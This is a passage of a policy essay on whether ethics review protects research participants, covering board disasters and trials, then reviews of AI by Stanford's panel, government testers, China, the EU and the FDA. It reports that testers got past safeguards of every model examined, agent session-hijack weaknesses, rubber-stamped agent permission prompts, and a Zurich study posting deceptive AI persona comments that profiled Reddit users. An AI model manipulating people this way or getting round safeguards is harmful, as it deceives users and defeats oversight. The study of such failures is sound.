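The main loss from centralising review is information about how boards differ. Most evidence of inconsistency comes from trials that many boards had to review, and single-board review is making such trials rare. Britain's Shared Ethical Debate exercises partly make up for this. The American rules require nothing similar, so American review could look more consistent merely because nobody can see the differences.

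Britain lets applicants appeal to a second committee, but this doesn't solve the problem, because nobody appeals against an approval. If every refused applicant appealed, and the boards had the error rates above and made independent mistakes, wrongful refusals would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while wrongful approvals would rise from 40 to 64 per cent. Few applicants may appeal, so the true effect is probably much smaller, but its direction is the same. An AI regulator that let developers appeal could offset this by sending a sample of its approvals to a second panel.

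### Safety before and after

None of these evaluations compares how many participants suffered harm before and after the change. The FDA expects single-board review to save time "without compromising human subject protections", but the studies it cites are about delay, cost and inconsistency. Morain and colleagues say the effect on protection is less clear than the effect on speed, and that the effect on speed may be smaller than expected.

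Either result is plausible. If one patient at each of ten hospitals has an unexplained seizure, ten local boards might each see an isolated event, while a single board would see a pattern. But a local board may know that a particular researcher is careless or that the hospital's emergency team is short of staff.

Serious injuries in research are rare enough that a before-and-after count might miss a real change, and the pandemic would distort the count. NIH would have learned more from a staggered start, with a lottery deciding which studies moved to a single board first. It could then have compared injuries, consent failures and the time taken to enrol the first patient between the two groups. The FDA could still do this, since its own rule isn't final.

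## Does review protect people?

Nobody counted injuries before and after the United States centralised its reviews, and nobody has done so for ethics review as a whole. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of 43 studies of American boards. The studies covered matters such as membership, speed and disagreement between boards, but none evaluated whether the boards protected participants effectively.

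Research from other countries doesn't show whether review protects people either. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers from 1979 to 2014, of which 147 examined administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. None reported a controlled trial of ethics review. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term in a measurable way. One early British study followed up the projects a committee had approved between 1970 and 1978. It found that 43 per cent had been completed and 20 per cent abandoned, but these figures don't show what happened to the patients.

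The federal government has known about the problem for decades. The health department's inspector general called for performance measures in 1998, and a presidential commission asked for systematic ways to assess protection in 2011. Officials revising the Common Rule considered a central database of adverse events, meaning any medical problem during a study, whatever its cause. According to GAO, they dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the data would be a valid measure. GAO concluded in 2023 that neither federal overseer had ever assessed how well boards protect people.

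### Progress since 2023

GAO recommended that the health department bring experts together to find ways to measure how effective research ethics boards are, and then use those methods. In May 2026 GAO still listed this recommendation as open and only partly addressed, and the last progress it recorded was from June 2024.

The department had passed the question to its advisory committee on research participants. SACHRP (2023) recommended more money for inspections, peer review and training, but conceded that these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness". It suggested defining a high-quality board as one whose well-trained members deliberate carefully, promote participants' protection and understanding, and don't burden researchers unnecessarily. A board could meet most of that definition without anyone knowing whether it made participants safer.

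By the end of July 2025 the government had removed both this committee and OHRP's director, Molly Klote. Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to fund a new staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule, and Defino reports that her dismissal disrupted this work.

Most of the remaining effort comes from the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), a group of researchers and research administrators that began in 2018. In an early study, *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, Abdirisak and other members examined ten tools for assessing the quality of ethics boards and found that eight had no way to assess what happened to participants.

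The AEREO consortium's publications are also largely about quality, process and membership. Its most relevant idea is to count "catches", the problems a board spots that could have harmed participants' rights or welfare. AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) still lists this as future work. A study of whether institutions collect information about participants' experiences is already under way. Arnold Ventures, which supports the consortium's work on reform, wants Congress to make the health department develop measures of effectiveness that include patient protection.

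### Why protection is hard to measure

It is hard to tell whether review protects people, mainly because too little research on people is done without it to provide a comparison group. Companies do run unreviewed experiments on their customers, but a test of two web page designs is a poor comparison for a drug trial.

Ethics boards also share the work of protecting participants with others. A drug trial may have a regulator that examines the animal data, a sponsor that visits the sites, and a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who look at the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. If nobody gets hurt, any of them might deserve the credit. An ethics board may also have deterred researchers from proposing the most dangerous studies.

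Serious harm is also rare, at least among healthy people. In 2015 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues pooled 394 early trials that the drug company Pfizer ran at its own units between 2004 and 2011, excluding trials of cancer drugs. Of the 11,028 people who took an experimental drug, 64 per cent had some adverse event, usually a mild one. There were no deaths and 34 serious adverse events, a category that includes any event that puts someone in hospital. According to Penn Today, half of the serious events, including a case of dengue fever, had no link to the drugs or the study procedures. That leaves about one related serious event for every 650 volunteers.

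A newer British analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, had similar results. It covers 65 trials at a unit in Leeds between 2016 and 2021. The 3,194 participants, nearly all healthy, had 15 serious adverse events, or about five per 1,000, compared with three per 1,000 at Pfizer. Trials giving a drug to people for the first time had fewer adverse events than the others, perhaps because they start with very low doses.

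All these trials had passed ethics review, so the figures show how safe early trials are with boards, regulators and experienced companies all in place, but not how much less safe they would be without the boards.

We can estimate from these figures how large a study would have to be to test whether review protects volunteers. Suppose weaker review doubled the rate of serious events from three per 1,000 volunteers to six. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual statistical threshold, a study would need about 7,800 volunteers under each kind of review. The total, 15,600, is more than the number of people given experimental drugs at Pfizer's three units in six and a half years. One company's record on its riskiest trials would be far too small. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) analyses 12 such studies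 that one Bayer department ran over 13 years. Only 370 men took an active drug, and at Pfizer's rate we would expect about one serious event among them from any cause.

Risk depends much more on the type of trial than on who reviewed it. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pools 170 early trials of cancer drugs in children. About 2.1 per cent of the children died from drug-related causes, while about 10 per cent had a measurable response to treatment. Boards accept such risks because these children often have few other options. If the government ranked boards by deaths, the board of a children's cancer hospital would rank near the bottom however carefully it worked.

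### Approved studies that went badly wrong

Investigators rarely look closely at what a board knew unless there has been a disaster. The best-known disasters can therefore show how review fails, but not how often it fails.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disease that stops the body clearing ammonia. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later from a massive immune reaction. The university's ethics board, the FDA and an NIH advisory committee on gene therapy had all reviewed the trial beforehand. They knew it was risky and had discussed who should bear the risk. The researchers had chosen adults with mild disease over dying newborns, partly because desperate parents might not be able to consent freely.

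The FDA later found that several earlier patients had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have paused the trial and told the agency. Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before treatment was above the protocol's limit. The consent form no longer mentioned monkeys that had died after a similar treatment. Another review before the trial would probably not have helped, because the researchers didn't follow the safeguards already in their plan. Someone checking the patients' results as they came in might have saved Gelsinger.

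The death of Ellen Roche is stronger evidence against a board. Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for a study there of how the lungs keep their airways open. In May 2001 she inhaled hexamethonium, a drug doctors had once used to treat high blood pressure, and died of lung failure a month later. This was the case in which federal agencies criticised the board for its minutes.

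The board had asked whether inhaling the drug was safe. The researcher replied with four papers covering 20 people, and the board accepted them. His search had relied on standard textbooks and a database that went back only to 1966, so he missed reports from the 1950s linking the drug to lung damage. A pharmacist or librarian could probably have found them in an afternoon. The study's first volunteer had also developed a cough, which the researcher didn't report to the board until Roche was ill. More review could well have prevented this death if it had included an independent search of the literature. Some boards may not see that as their job. Shum and colleagues note that in interviews some American board members have said they don't feel qualified to judge a study's science.

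The TGN1412 trial in London is harder to judge. TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated the immune system, and it had never been tested in humans. On 13 March 2006, a contractor gave it to six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital, about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The medicines regulator and a local ethics committee had both approved the protocol. The animal results they had were reassuring, since monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher for their weight. Nobody knew then that the monkeys' immune cells would react so differently from human ones. The committee could hardly have demanded the laboratory tests that might have given a warning, because they were developed later, several of them by NIBSC, the British institute that investigated the drug.

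The ethics committee could have questioned the timetable. If the contractor had treated one man and waited a day, five others would have escaped injury. Greg Koski, a former director of OHRP, suspected that boards everywhere assumed researchers would do this, but he pointed out in Relias Media's *UK clinical trial disaster highlights how much the industry still doesn’t know* that no regulation required it. A working party of the Royal Statistical Society (2007) later recommended a proper interval between volunteers. Grace Williams, who studies medical ethics and law, argues that with better guidance and independent scientific advice the committee might not have approved the protocol as it stood. This is plausible, but the public knows little about the committee's discussion. Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park* notes that the committee's role was outside the remit of the government's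 expert group, though the group considered it anyway.

Ten years later, a trial in the French city of Rennes killed one volunteer and left others with neurological injuries. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked an enzyme in the nervous system. Dozens of people had already taken it at lower doses or only once without serious harm. The group that fell ill took 50 milligrams a day, after the previous group had taken 20. A regional ethics committee and the French medicines agency had approved this plan. Experts appointed by the agency later criticised the size of the increase and the planned doses, which far exceeded what was needed to block the enzyme. A pharmacologist reading the protocol could have raised the same objections, though the drug's effect on the brain was unexpected.

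The worst mistake in the Rennes drug trial came after approval. The first man to fall ill went into hospital on a Sunday evening, and staff gave the other five another dose the next morning. PPD, a company that runs trials for drug makers, calls the London and Rennes disasters "potentially avoidable to some degree".

Drug regulators had cleared all of these trials except the one at Hopkins. This supports the earlier worry that reviewers share blind spots, since each regulator had scientists on staff and still cleared the trial. But in all four cases, a reviewer who knew nothing about the particular danger could have limited the damage by insisting on a slow start, independent checks of early results and a firm rule for stopping. Lidz's recordings suggest that boards often neglect plans for monitoring safety.

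Disasters in early trials are rare. Penn Today reports that more than 100,000 healthy people a year take part in early trials of drugs other than cancer treatments, so about a million may have taken part between the London and Rennes disasters. Any trial that a board made safer in those years would have looked the same as other trials in which nothing went wrong.

### SUPPORT: did the board fail?

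Everyone agrees that something went wrong in the cases above, but people still disagree about SUPPORT, the American trial that kept premature babies at higher or lower oxygen levels. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) criticized the trial's consent forms in 2013.

The trial enrolled 1,316 babies. In the lower-oxygen group, 19.9 per cent died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2 per cent in the higher-oxygen group, or one extra death for every 27 babies. But severe eye disease affected 8.6 per cent of survivors in the lower-oxygen group, compared with 17.9 per cent in the higher-oxygen group.

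OHRP argued that death and blindness were foreseeable risks, because the researchers were running the trial partly to find out whether oxygen levels affected them, and that the researchers should have told parents about these risks. Being in the trial could also change a baby's treatment. A baby whose doctor would have chosen an oxygen level near the top of the accepted range might be assigned to the bottom.

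The trial's defenders, including the leaders of the NIH, replied that both levels were within normal care and that nobody knew beforehand which was better. On this view, a baby in the trial faced no more risk on average than one outside it. Two groups, each with more than 40 scholars, published opposing letters in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Families sued, but a federal court ruled against them in 2015 because they couldn't show that the trial had caused their children's injuries.

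OHRP put its action on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable. It issued a draft in 2014 and, according to GAO, was still working on the final version in January 2023.

OHRP seems to have the better argument about the consent forms. Parents deciding whether to let chance determine their baby's oxygen level would want to know that the researchers were comparing death rates. That doesn't mean the board should have stopped the trial. It led American paediatricians to change their guidelines in favour of higher oxygen, which has presumably saved other babies. Whether the board looks negligent or wise depends on whether we judge it by deaths among the babies in the lower-oxygen group or by the lives the results saved. Any measure of effectiveness therefore has to settle first whose welfare counts.

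### Evidence that review helps

The case for ethics boards usually starts with what researchers did without them. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 American studies he considered unethical. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with throat infections, and 25 of the men developed rheumatic fever. In another, researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 hospital patients, telling them only that they would receive "some cells".

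Beecher also roughly estimated how common such work was. He read 100 consecutive studies of human beings in a leading journal from 1964 and thought 12 were unethical. A modern board would be very unlikely to approve the penicillin or cancer studies, and a leading journal today would surely contain fewer like them.

But much else changed in those years. Congress tightened drug law in 1962 and required researchers to seek consent in most drug trials. Courts began to expect doctors to tell patients more. Medical schools began to teach research ethics, journals started asking about consent, and reporters learned that research abuses made front-page news. Comparing 1964 with today therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes. Beecher put more faith in a conscientious investigator than in rules.

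Review didn't always stop abuse. In 1969, the government convened a panel to consider whether to end the Tuskegee syphilis study, and nearly all its members favoured continuing. The panel wasn't an ethics board in the modern sense, and it had no members from outside medicine. The study continued until a newspaper story led to its end three years later.

More direct evidence comes from experiments that researchers redesigned to get approval. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Many trembled and sweated, and in the best-known version 65 per cent went to the maximum of 450 volts. Jerry Burger repeated the study in 2006 with changes meant to satisfy an ethics board. A clinical psychologist screened out people who might be especially distressed, researchers told volunteers three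 times that they could leave, and each session ended once the volunteer had decided whether to go past 150 volts. In Milgram's study, most people who passed that point had continued to the end.

Burger found that 70 per cent of volunteers were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in a comparable version of Milgram's experiment. The new design spared volunteers the most stressful part and still gave a useful answer, though it couldn't show how many would have reached 450 volts. Review probably deserves much of the credit, because Burger had to find a version that a board would accept.

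In Lidz's recordings, boards make many more requests that should reduce risk, and British committees sometimes refuse studies outright. But a refusal or a requested change protects someone only if the board was right about the danger, and Green's study of the veterans' clinics showed that some demands increase risk. Nobody has checked a large set of these changes to see which ones made participants safer.

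Protection also means preventing wrongs that cause no injury. The patients injected with cancer cells apparently did not develop cancer from them, but the researchers wronged them by hiding what was in the syringe. A measure based on injuries would leave out this wrong and most of what boards do, since they spend so much of their time on consent.

Abuse in a study can also harm people outside it by destroying trust. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that the 1972 news about the Tuskegee study led older Black men to see doctors less often and reduced life expectancy for Black men at age 45 by up to a year and a half. Their method compares groups nearer to and further from Tuskegee, geographically and socially, so the exact figure depends on the assumption that nothing else made those groups diverge after 1972. Even a much smaller effect would exceed the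 direct harm to the men in the study. Ethics boards might justify a lot of paperwork if they prevent one such scandal in a generation, but nobody has tested whether they do.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In a recent case, an ethics committee saw a problem with a study but had no power to stop it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They wanted to know whether language models could change people's minds. Some comments were written as invented characters, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

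The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, from the researchers, and told the users in April 2025.

A faculty ethics committee had considered the plan a year earlier. Swiss law requires binding review mainly for research on disease and on how the human body works, so the committee could only give advice. It told the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. They went ahead without doing the last two. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments partway through without consulting the committee again.

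After the outcry, the university formally warned the lead researcher, the team agreed not to publish, and the committee said it would review such work more strictly. These steps came too late to protect the people who had confided in a fictional rape survivor.

The committee had noticed the problems that later caused the scandal, but it lacked the power to make a binding decision. Such a decision would at least have forced the researchers to negotiate. It might not have stopped them, because many ethics rules let a board waive consent for low-risk research if telling people about the experiment would spoil it, as it would have here. Boards might well have disagreed about whether the risk was low. Nobody has shown that any user suffered lasting harm, and the main complaint is that the researchers deceived and manipulated people who had never agreed to take part.

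### How to find out

Researchers could collect the missing evidence, and the cheapest place to start would be the boards' existing files, using the consortium's idea of counting the problems that boards catch. For several hundred studies, they could collect the first version of the protocol and the version the board approved. Experts who didn't know which was which would then rate the risk to participants in both. This would show how often review made a study safer, how often it made no difference and how often it made things worse. Several experts would have to rate each pair, because experts, like boards, disagree about risk.

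Protocols with planted flaws, like those Goldman and Katz sent out, would test the same skill more strictly. GAO lists mock protocols among the methods that experts have proposed and says nobody has studied them widely. Boards can be reluctant to take part in such tests, but a regulator can help. Britain's Health Research Authority supported the WHEAT study by Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*.

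Neither method follows what happens to participants, which would take a randomised trial. It would be wrong to let dangerous drug studies skip review for the sake of an experiment, but a trial could use low-risk studies. A group of universities could take interviews, surveys and studies of stored samples that now get expedited review, and assign half by lottery to a lighter process. In that half, researchers would register the study, confirm that it met a short list of conditions and begin at once, while staff audited a random sample. American law allows the head of a federal agency to waive the usual rules for particular research, so the trial wouldn't need a new statute.

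Injuries would be too rare to compare in such studies. The researchers could instead ask participants whether they understood what they had agreed to, whether they felt free to refuse and whether anything had upset them. They could also count complaints, privacy breaches and how many days each study took to begin.

Suppose that 70 per cent of participants under ordinary review could name their study's main risk, and the trial needed to detect a fall to 65 per cent. That would take about 1,370 people in each group if their answers were independent. But people in the same study read the same consent form, so their answers will be alike. With 20 participants per study and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the trial would need almost twice as many people, about 2,700 in each group, or roughly 270 studies altogether. The median organisation in AAHRPP's survey had 662 active expedited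 studies, so a handful of universities could manage this within a year or two. If participants did just as well under the lighter process, boards could spend the time saved on riskier research.

For riskier studies, a trial could compare strict review with lenient review, so that every study would still be reviewed. Britain's committees differ in how often they refuse applications, so the Health Research Authority could assign applications to them by lottery. Researchers would then follow every application, including refused ones, and count the serious injuries and useful results in each group. Because there are about 4,000 decisions a year and few serious injuries, the trial would take many years. It would also need a reliable way to link committee files to injury reports. It would address the choice governments usually face, which is how strict to be.

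All these designs start with applications already submitted, so they would miss studies that the board deters researchers from proposing. To detect deterrence, evaluators would have to assign whole universities or departments by lottery and announce the result in advance. If the departments with lighter review began to propose more intrusive studies, that would indicate that the board had been deterring them. If they proposed the same studies as before and only started them sooner, fear of the board had probably not been keeping their research safe.

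## How existing reviews of AI have performed

Several kinds of body already review AI before anyone funds, releases or uses it. They are much younger than ethics boards, and few have published evidence of what they achieve.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The AI review that most closely copies an ethics board is at Stanford University. American ethics boards must leave aside a study's long-range effects, and many consider research on an algorithm outside their rules because it isn't about a person. Most AI research at Stanford therefore went ahead without a board's review. In 2020 a group of academics there set up the Ethics and Society Review, a panel that considers harm to society rather than to research participants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), written by the panel's founders, describes its first year.

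The panel's power comes from money. A Stanford institute that funds AI research won't release a grant until the researchers have completed the review, which goes like this:

1. With their grant application, the researchers submit a statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also say how the project's design will reduce those risks.
2. The institute judges the applications on merit and sends the panel the ones it would like to fund.
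3. At least two academics read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from another. Each rates their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must answer its comments.
5. Those researchers and the panel go back and forth until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

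In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a reply on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

One of the large grants was for an AI tutor. The panel noticed that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect the poorer students who drop out most. The researchers promised to test the tutor with diverse groups and to work with experts on educational equity. They also agreed to design it assuming a teacher would be in the room.

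The panel got a weaker commitment from researchers developing technology to sense stress at work. Employers or repressive governments could use this technology for surveillance. The researchers' reply covered data protection but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised to explain the privacy features in all their papers, and the panel accepted this. The promise might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop a company from leaving the features out.

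Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard from 23 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced their project's design. The journal version, *Ethics and Society Review*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the 58 per cent figure. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't respond, the share across all 35 would be about 38 per cent.

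Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. But the panel had supported every researcher in the survey, which probably made them like the process more, and a few had applied to this grant programme because it included the review. Because the survey took place after the review, it can't show what the researchers would have done without the panel. A change of design also isn't necessarily an improvement.

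Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the grants, reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. The most common risk was bias, in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent.

In one case, a review panel's form helped researchers catch a risk in their own project. They planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the form led them to realise that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel thought their first precautions were too weak. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel began work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

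The submission doesn't report how many proposals the panel had opposed by then, whether researchers kept their promises in the projects they finished, or whether those projects did less harm. The panel has also reviewed only about 30 or 40 proposals a year, far fewer than a typical university's ethics boards handle. David Magnus, another of the founders, called scaling it up the biggest challenge.

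### Ethics boards and AI health research

Ordinary ethics boards review some AI research, especially in hospitals. A study testing whether a new algorithm detects strokes sooner, for example, needs approval like any other trial if the result could change patients' treatment. But developers often train such an algorithm on old scans with the names removed, which may not count as research on people. A hospital also does not need its ethics board's approval to buy the finished product for routine care. The board may therefore review the algorithm only for the trial, or not at all.

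Phoebe Friesen, who defended boards' discretion in the debate about consistency, co-wrote *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (2021), which examined whether boards could handle this problem and recommended ways to adapt them. In 2025 the Multi-Regional Clinical Trials Center, a research policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, issued a framework to help boards review clinical research involving AI.

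Guidance of this kind should help a board that doesn't know what to ask about an algorithm, but it can't give the board authority over work the law doesn't cover. There seem to be no national figures on how many AI studies boards review or refuse, and no study of whether their review makes patients safer.

### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments test frontier models before release, mostly by agreement with the companies. The American tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major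 U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

Britain set up its own body, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had tested more than 30 models and found ways past the safeguards of every system it examined. Neither body's agreements give it the power to refuse a release, so a company can release a model despite a worrying result.

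Their tests have nonetheless led to changes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Together they could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

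This is better evidence of protection than most ethics boards can offer, because someone tried the attack and could repeat it after the fix, whereas a board reviews only a written plan. But OpenAI chose which findings to publicise, and fixing particular weaknesses doesn't show that few others remain.

### The voluntary framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to design a new framework for testing models with advanced hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration withdrew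 it after the former White House adviser David Sacks objected, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Within weeks, though, the government restricted releases in other ways. A Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes the directive as an export control order.

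The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and officials approved access customer by customer. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the White House made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Tom's Hardware reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without the agencies' approval.

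Altman hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later. That would be a short delay for an ethics board, but a company can't plan around a request that has no published criteria or deadline. OpenAI also argued that keeping the model from people who defend computer systems left critical infrastructure more exposed. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the harm it describes is real and should be counted among the losses from delay. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm that the restrictions prevented or caused.

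The framework has remained secret. It was ready by its August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and obtained 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

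The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't apply to deadlines, appeals or the number of models it has assessed. The secrecy also makes errors hard to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

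### Who controls the testers

The testing centre has also lost some of its distance from politicians. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

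The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change presumably follows from an order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The earlier evidence on capture concerned reviewers who depend on the people they review. Here the pressure could come from a government that wants American companies to win a technological race and also wants to keep dangerous models from its rivals. Those aims could make the centre's reviews too lenient or too strict. Without published results, outsiders can't tell which, or whether the White House has changed any of the findings.

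The US government's priorities have already affected the British testers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the United States had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations and did not give it to the institute.

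Britain could do little about this because its access depends on the companies' goodwill. Giving the British testers the model later may cause only delay, but if they don't get it until after release, the public loses the benefit of a second reviewer.

### China's registration of generative AI

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of the services it accepts, but apparently not how many it rejects.

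The technical standard that China issued in February 2024 limits both wrong answers to forbidden questions and wrong refusals of acceptable ones. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. These limits are much more precise than the criteria for ethics boards, and two testers with the same questions should usually agree. But many of the forbidden answers are political, such as those that undermine state power. A model could pass by censoring well, and its score would be weak evidence that it was safe in other ways.

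Precise limits haven't made the process predictable for everyone. An employee of one AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt for unclear reasons. It asked its peers what to change, guessed, and passed on its second attempt. The whole process took months. American researchers learn a board's unwritten preferences in much the same way.

China has registered hundreds of services and has strong AI companies, so compulsory approval hasn't stopped its industry from growing. Nobody outside the government can say how much faster the industry would have grown without it. No public evaluation has examined whether registered services do less harm than they would without approval.

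### The European Union's outside assessors

The European Union's AI Act makes limited use of prior approval. A company doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model, although it has other duties. The Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, but most providers of these systems may check their own compliance. It requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices.

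The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The assessors therefore have no record under the Act yet.

The review of medical devices has the same two problems as independent ethics boards. The assessors, called notified bodies, charge the manufacturers they assess, and a manufacturer can choose among them. One notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010 inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Like ethics boards, TÜV Rheinland had relied heavily on what the company showed it.

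The EU tightened its rules after the scandal, and the assessors then couldn't keep up. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to move older devices to the new rules, partly because it feared that hospitals would run short of equipment. An approval law that takes effect before there are enough qualified assessors can cause delays even if each assessment is quick.

### AI medical devices in the United States

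The best data on AI products after approval come from medical devices in the United States. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Nearly all had come through a route called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and often doesn't require a new clinical trial. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

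*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

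A recall doesn't necessarily mean a patient was hurt, since many only require a software correction. The 6 per cent also doesn't measure how often the FDA was wrong, because many of the devices were new and had had little time to fail, and some faults may never come to light. For example, if an algorithm misses slightly more tumours than it should, doctors may blame the difficulty of the scans.

The early recalls suggest that some faults could have been found before authorisation. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. Only 56 per cent of the summaries reported a study of clinical performance, and 24 per cent explicitly stated that none had been done. More testing might have caught some of the faults that led to recalls, but it would also have delayed patients' access to useful devices.

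The FDA has adapted its process to software that changes after approval. A company can submit a plan describing the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. Ethics boards require researchers to get permission for nearly every change, a rule that would be a poor fit for a product updated every month.

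The recall data can't show how many patients the FDA's review protected, because no similar group of devices skipped it. Researchers can still use the data to find approved devices that failed and see what evidence the reviewer had, but ethics boards have no equivalent list of failures.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

AI agents that write software and operate computers often ask permission before they act. The user then becomes the approval body and may have to decide dozens of times a day. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

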